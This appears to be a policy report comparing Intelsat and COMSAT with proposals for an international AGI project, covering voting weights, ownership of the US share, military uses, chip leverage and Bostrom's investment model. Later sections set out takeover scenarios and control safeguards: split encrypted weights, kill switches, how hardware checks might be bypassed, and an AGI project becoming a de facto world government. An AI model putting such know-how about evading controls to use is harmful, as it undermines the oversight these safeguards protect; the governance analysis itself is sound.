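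| Equity that votes | Total points | US share of the vote | Further points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10 per cent reserve | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| All except the 23 per cent for sale | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' equity | 67 | 77.6% | None |

If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the US would hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough for a two-thirds majority by itself. It might also start with this share, because the project would sell the 23 per cent in stages and nobody would hold those shares before the first sale. Other countries would need to buy more than 1 percentage point to bring the US below two-thirds, or more than 11 if the reserve doesn't vote. The US could therefore control some of the most important early decisions, including the choice of contractor.

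If a major decision needed two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares, and only the founders could vote, the same division of equity could give almost every founder a veto instead of leaving the US in sole control. There would be 67 votes available and 66.7 needed, so any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block the decision.

As a second safeguard, MacAskill's main proposal requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision. The US would need five of the other eight founders to reach that threshold, and any four founders could block a decision whatever their shares. This would protect the allies much better than the voting weights do.

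But the draft treaty leaves this safeguard out and requires only two-thirds of the vote for major decisions. The omission may be an accident, but the treaty counts its own amendment as a major decision, so the US could rewrite it alone with 67.5 per cent of the vote. COMSAT could never make Intelsat's important decisions alone, because it always needed at least 8.5 points from other members.

### Who would hold the American share?

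Neither the 2025 paper nor the 2026 design proposes a COMSAT for AI. The paper describes COMSAT only as part of Intelsat's history. The design gives 52 per cent to "the US" without naming a body to hold it, but presumably the government would. MacAskill would reserve the board for countries, partly to make the project more acceptable to governments. A company could cast the American vote, as COMSAT did in Intelsat, only if an AGI treaty allowed signatories other than governments, as Intelsat's did.

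The project would still need a manager, which was COMSAT's other job. The draft treaty's management section says only that the project will contract one or more companies to develop AGI. Somebody would also have to write the specifications, compare the bids, check the work and advise the board on whether a model was ready. If the contractor did all this, it would be judging its own product. An international staff could do it instead, as Intelsat's members had come to want by 1969, so the need for a manager is not in itself a reason to create an American company.

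At least three kinds of body could hold the US share and cast its vote. The comparison below is this report's analysis and goes beyond what Hadshar and MacAskill wrote.

| US vehicle | Who owns the US share? | Who votes? | Who builds? | Who profits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government | The Treasury | An official | AI companies under contract | The public, with fees for contractors |
| A new company chartered by Congress | The company, and so its shareholders | The company, on government instructions | AI companies under contract, or the new company | The company's shareholders |
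| An existing AI company with a federal stake | The company, and so its shareholders, including the government | The company, if Congress and the treaty allow it | The same company, perhaps alongside rivals | The company's shareholders, including the government |

Government ownership fits the 2026 design best. An official could vote to delay a model without explaining lost income to shareholders. But Congress would have to provide the money, and the government would need staff who understood the technology well enough to question the contractors. Departments could also disagree over the vote, as the State Department and the FCC did over COMSAT. The president would probably control the majority vote directly, which makes the agreement of the other founders more important.

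A chartered company could raise private money, and COMSAT's share sale suggests that investors might be keen, although the sums would be far larger. But its shareholders would earn more if the project deployed its models sooner, so a company with 52 per cent of the votes would have a financial reason to oppose every pause. MacAskill wants a monopoly largely so that the project can slow down when it needs to, and this incentive would undermine that purpose. If AI companies owned part of the chartered company, as the carriers owned part of COMSAT, they would also have a say in which of them got the contracts.

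Congress could reduce these conflicts by capping the shareholders' returns, keeping AI companies off the board, or reserving deployment votes for the government. Each restriction would make the shares less attractive or the company less independent, and with enough of them the company would be little more than a way for the government to borrow money.

An existing AI company could start fastest because it already has researchers, models and customers. But it would vote on contracts it was also bidding for, and on whether its competitors could train large models. COMSAT had conflicts of interest too, but it bought its satellites from other companies. A federal stake would give the public part of the profits but would not remove any of these conflicts.

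### The 2026 talks on federal stakes

The third option has some connection to current events. On 5 June 2026, President Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic was staying out. The next day, Chen's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (2026) reported that the terms of a deal with OpenAI were not final.

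On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5 per cent of the company. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) describes a wider plan in which each leading American AI company would put 5 per cent of its equity into a single government vehicle. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round. Executives suggested copying the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

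At that point the talks were preliminary, and it was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals supported the plan, which would probably need an act of Congress. The administration had already bought 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, so a federal stake had a precedent.

Such a stake would be very different from the government's role in COMSAT. The 1962 Act gave the government several kinds of control over the company but no shares in it. The reported plan for AI companies offers a share of the profits but little control, since a 5 per cent shareholder can usually be outvoted on everything. It includes no directors appointed by the president, no power to instruct a company on its dealings abroad and no seat in an international body.

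The government was also already influencing the release of AI models without owning any of these companies. According to NBC Palm Springs, the White House had recently asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT 5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Export controls had held up Anthropic's Claude models until the government lifted the controls after negotiations. Regulation probably gives Washington more control over AI companies than a small shareholding would.

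If Congress later chose a fund with 5 per cent of every leading American AI company to hold the US share in an Intelsat for AGI, one advantage would be that the fund had little financial reason to prefer one American company to another. An extra dollar of profit at any of them would be worth the same five cents to the fund. But it would still gain when American companies won contracts over foreign ones, and when the project deployed a model early.

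## Where does the comparison with AGI fail?

In their 2025 paper for Forethought, Hadshar and MacAskill name four differences between satellites and AGI. They think two of these, AGI's much larger potential benefits and the greater US dependence on allies to build it, make an Intelsat-style agreement easier to reach. They think the other two, AGI's greater military importance and the smaller part governments have played in developing it, make an agreement harder but not impossible. They say less about a fifth difference, which is probably the most serious. In 1964 everybody expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, whereas the lead in AI may grow.

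### Larger benefits

Hadshar and MacAskill cite 2024 estimates of about $23 billion for the satellite communications market and over $600 billion for the AI market. AGI could be worth far more, since by definition it could do almost any kind of work. They argue that this makes allies more likely to join on terms that favour the US, because even a small share would be worth a lot. They also propose sharing the gains with non-members, especially those with nuclear weapons, and among groups within each member country, so that no government or agency becomes overwhelmingly dominant.

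This argument works better for income than for security. A founder with 2 per cent of the project's equity might become very rich, but its security would depend on its strength relative to the country with 52 per cent. If the US expects to build AGI anyway, it also loses more with each percentage point it gives away as the total benefits grow. Larger benefits therefore help to persuade the allies, who already had the clearer reasons to join, but may make the US harder to persuade.

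### Military uses

Satellites had military uses too. The Defense Department wanted to send all its unclassified messages over the civilian network. Armed forces built separate systems for their secrets, and American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. Intelsat could still succeed because its members didn't need those secrets to run a telephone service.

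Commercial and military AI are much harder to separate, since the same model can write software for a bank and help plan an attack. Palantir's Maven system helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began in February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, at the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

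Hadshar and MacAskill reply that the project could limit membership to the Five Eyes, or give a few founders full access and everybody else less. They add more tentatively that AI might be able to check that nobody uses the base models for military purposes. They also think states would share more readily if AGI helped defenders more than attackers. But under MacAskill's 2026 design, the US would have to share its most sensitive technology with four founders from outside the Five Eyes, which are included because they matter to the chip supply. The US could keep a separate military AGI, as it kept separate military satellites, but then the joint project would have no monopoly and the allies would have a vote over only the less important system.

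A reader of Forethought's paper raised the related objection online that a multilateral project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, which alone could make the project undesirable. The reply from the paper's side was that some spread may be good because it reduces concentration of power. The project could limit further spread by admitting few members, requiring strong security from contractors and giving founders only encrypted pieces of the model weights. Member countries would also have less reason to develop frontier AI themselves and perhaps publish it.

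These measures could help, but they would remove much of what attracted Europe to Intelsat, whose members had free access to its inventions and technical data. An ally that cannot examine the technology would have to rely on its votes and on what the contractor chooses to tell it.

### An industry with rich incumbents

The US government developed much of the early satellite technology through the Defense Department and NASA, and governments had by then regulated telecommunications for at least half a century. By contrast, private companies lead AI development and own almost all the advanced chips. Hastings-Woodhouse also sees this private control as a departure from the history of nuclear weapons, space and telecommunications (*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025).

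Hadshar and MacAskill expect governments to become more involved in AI as it needs more energy and money and becomes more important to national security. They think governments' limited involvement so far could make a joint project harder to run unless governments can quickly hire experts from elsewhere.

They were right to expect more government involvement. By late 2026 the White House was influencing model releases, and Illinois had passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). But governments have mostly regulated AI rather than developed it. In the 1960s the US government could offer COMSAT launches that no other Western supplier could provide. AI companies want power plants and permits from the government, but they already have the models.

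A COMSAT-like AI company would also face established competitors, a problem Hadshar and MacAskill don't discuss. Nobody was selling a regular satellite service when Congress passed the Act, although AT&T's Telstar satellite had carried live television a month earlier, in July 1962. Congress could therefore give COMSAT the market by overriding AT&T's plans, without displacing an existing business. A new AI company would have to overtake several rich companies, absorb them or give them contracts.

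An AGI project would also need far more money. COMSAT's share sale raised about $2 billion in today's money. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Not all of this is for AI, but together the four companies plan to spend roughly as much each day as COMSAT's share sale raised.

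The government could try to compel the incumbents instead. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the government make companies accept contracts for national defence and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government directed enough computing power to one project, it could in effect ban frontier training elsewhere without nationalising any company. Whether it could do this in practice is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

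### Chips instead of ground stations

The US needed other countries' consent for satellites, but not their technology. An international body in which each country had one vote allocated the radio frequencies, so developing countries had a say. An international call also needed a ground station at each end, so a foreign government could refuse to cooperate at any time while the system ran.

To build AGI, the US also needs foreign technology. Hadshar and MacAskill point to the chipmaker TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and describe both as currently irreplaceable. They also think some researchers would rather join a multilateral project than an American one. They conclude that allies could get better terms than Europe got in 1964, and that the US would have more to gain from an agreement. The talks might take longer, because countries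 with more bargaining power can hold out for what they want.

This is a strong reply for the period before an agreement, but the allies' leverage over the US may not last. Chips that have already been delivered keep working if the supply stops, and Hadshar and MacAskill accept that US dependence on the allies could end once the US owns enough chips to develop AGI or builds its own chip industry. An embargo would hurt a country that is still expanding its data centres much more than one that already has AGI. In addition, Taiwan is not a founder in MacAskill's design, so the founders could not threaten to withhold TSMC's chips without help from outside the project.

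An AGI project has no natural equivalent of the foreign ground station. It could run every model in American data centres and sell access over the internet. Other governments could close their markets to it, but they would then lose the service. MacAskill's plan to put half the computing power outside the US can be seen as a way to give other countries the lasting leverage that ground stations gave them.

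### The cost of a mistake

When a satellite failed, its owners lost money and some callers lost their connection. Unsafe AGI could harm everyone, including people in countries that never joined the project. This changes the risk of putting a profit-seeking company in charge, an arrangement that neither the 2025 paper nor the 2026 design covers.

COMSAT and the other investors paid for most of their own failures, so they had good reason to avoid them. Shareholders in an AGI company would share in all of its profits but could lose no more than they had invested, however much damage the company did. They could therefore gain from a gamble that was terrible for everybody else. Directors appointed by the president would offer little protection if, like COMSAT's, they owed their loyalty to the company.

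Hastings-Woodhouse proposes stronger controls for a project under direct US government control, and Congress could impose similar ones on a company. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe, so that the people managing the risks weren't also the ones assessing them. COMSAT's supervisors never had to meet such a standard, because nothing they approved could do comparable harm.

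### What is a promise to renegotiate worth?

The 1964 bargain worked because both sides expected the American lead to shrink. That expectation made a promise to renegotiate valuable to Europe even without guaranteed terms.

If AGI widens the American lead, delay favors the US. The allies would have the most bargaining power before the project started, while the US still wanted their chips, money and researchers. By the time the terms were renegotiated, the US might have AI that could do research, design chips and strengthen its armed forces. Allies that accepted temporary terms would be putting off the main negotiation until their position was weaker. They should therefore want permanent terms at the start, and the US should be happy to wait.

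Hadshar and MacAskill recognise part of this problem but see it as a reason for the US to hesitate. A US government that expected to dominate the later talks might sign readily, and the allies would have more reason to refuse.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the first AGI project becomes a de facto world government. The project's board decides what values and instructions to train into the AI. If progress then accelerates enough, the project soon has superintelligence and could automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. The note calls this speculative but plausible. It recommends a time-limited arrangement with a binding agreement to renegotiate, on the grounds that people will design better institutions once they have had more time to think and AI to help them. This is a good argument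 against permanent terms, but it doesn't explain who could enforce the agreement against a country that had taken control of such a project.

It isn't clear yet whether AI is speeding up its own development enough to produce such a lead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the two- to four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). If progress stays gradual, other countries may catch up and the 1964 bargain could work again.

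MacAskill thinks the US is more likely to join if its leaders believe in an intelligence explosion. But an intelligence explosion is also the scenario in which the promise to renegotiate is worth least to other countries.

### Would kill switches and split weights help?

MacAskill's technical safeguards against an American takeover include encrypted model weights and kill switches, and the encryption is simpler to design. Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method, can split the key among the nine founders so that any six can reconstruct it, while five learn nothing about it. The US would then need five other founders to unlock a model.

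The weights are only safe while they are encrypted, however. The project has to decrypt a model to run it, and half of the computers would be on American territory. Secure chips could make it difficult to copy the weights, but a government with physical possession of the machines, good engineers and enough time might still succeed.

MacAskill doesn't say how many founders must agree to use the kill switches. If one is enough, a single government could stop the project over an unrelated quarrel. If all nine must agree, the US could protect itself by refusing. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) describes a solution for a different kind of project. Each of M countries periodically sends the data centres a signed message, and the centres run only while they receive messages from at least N countries. If the eight founders other than the US held the keys and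 N were five, it would take four of them to shut the centres down by withholding their messages.

The US might still replace the hardware that checks for the messages, so the other founders would have to notice in time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests combining verification built into chips with international oversight modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors. This might reveal a takeover earlier but would not prevent one.

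The value of the safeguards depends on how many countries would have to cooperate in a takeover. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* includes a simple model in a footnote, which assumes a 20 per cent chance that the leader of a democracy wants to make the project autocratic. If the leaders of n countries would have to cooperate, the chance that they all want this is 0.2 to the power of n, or 0.16 per cent for four countries. If the encryption works and a takeover needs six founders, the chance falls to 0.0064 per cent. If the US can seize the data centres alone, the chance is 20 per cent. The model treats each leader's aims as independent, which is optimistic because authoritarian movements can spread across borders.

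Even perfect switches would not fully fix the interim bargain, because the US could block new terms without seizing anything. To overcome this, the allies would have to threaten to switch off a project their own economies might depend on. Still, that threat would give them more bargaining power than a promise alone, and it would not weaken as the US stockpiled chips.

As another protection, MacAskill suggests in *How to make the future better* that important new institutions should need reauthorisation after a set period. Intelsat's interim terms, by contrast, continued until new ones replaced them. But if an AGI project expired, the US would still have half of the data centres on its territory and probably the companies that built the models. A treaty that automatically reduced the American vote on a fixed date would protect the allies better, if they could enforce it.

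### Bostrom's alternative

Bostrom would build on existing AI companies rather than create an Intelsat for AGI. In his "open global investment" model, people, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in one or more AI companies. Even rival countries could invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent each. The host government, most likely the US, would regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing unsafe models. It would also promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force out foreign shareholders.

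Bostrom's case for his own model is mainly practical. A treaty would take longer to negotiate, whereas company law and property rights already exist and are well tested. Governments might struggle to fund a dominant joint project, but private investors and existing pension and sovereign wealth funds could finance companies. AI companies would also prefer new shareholders to a publicly backed competitor, and might not be satisfied with contract work from one. As of June 2025, Bostrom thought the world already roughly fit his model.

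He also expects private ownership to make the US less likely to seize the project, because rich and powerful Americans would lose money if it did. He compares this to multinational companies partnering with prominent local families in countries with weak legal protections. The government would still have a veto over the company, and the company could refuse to build something it thought too dangerous.

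Bostrom accepts that an Intelsat for AGI would have some advantages. People might see a collaboration between governments as more legitimate than a foreign company. A company's taxes go mainly to its home country, so other governments might prefer a joint project whose profits the US doesn't tax. China might also be more willing to close its own projects for an intergovernmental body than for an American company, though he thinks it is very unlikely to do so for either.

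Bostrom's model is in one way closer to COMSAT than MacAskill's, because it centres on a private company under government supervision. But the 1962 Act kept foreign ownership of COMSAT low, and other countries got their influence through Intelsat. Under Bostrom's model they would get much of their influence by buying shares, which might carry few votes. His example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If 1 per cent of the shares were in the top class and the rest in the bottom one, the owners of that 1 per cent would have about 91 per cent of the votes. A company could therefore spread its profits widely while a small group kept control.

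Bostrom defends his model as fairer than a nationalised American project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population. He calculates that ownership of such a project would have a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) of about 0.96, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. This is a reasonable argument against nationalisation, but a much weaker one against an Intelsat for AGI, which would also give other countries a share.

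Forethought's deeper objection is that corporate governance was not designed to control political power. A chief executive with AGI might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, the largest shareholders would hold power that ought to belong to the public. Forethought also expects the government to step in eventually, creating a hurried national project without foreign members. But in the same note, Forethought considers a private company less likely than a government project to become a world government, because the company's own government could overpower it.

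Bostrom's model also depends on an American promise that would become more tempting to break as AGI became more valuable. He therefore suggests some of the same protections as MacAskill, including data centres abroad and kill switches. He also says a company could start under ordinary law and add a treaty later. This would be quicker than negotiating a treaty first, but if the American lead grew in the meantime, foreign governments would have little left to bargain with.
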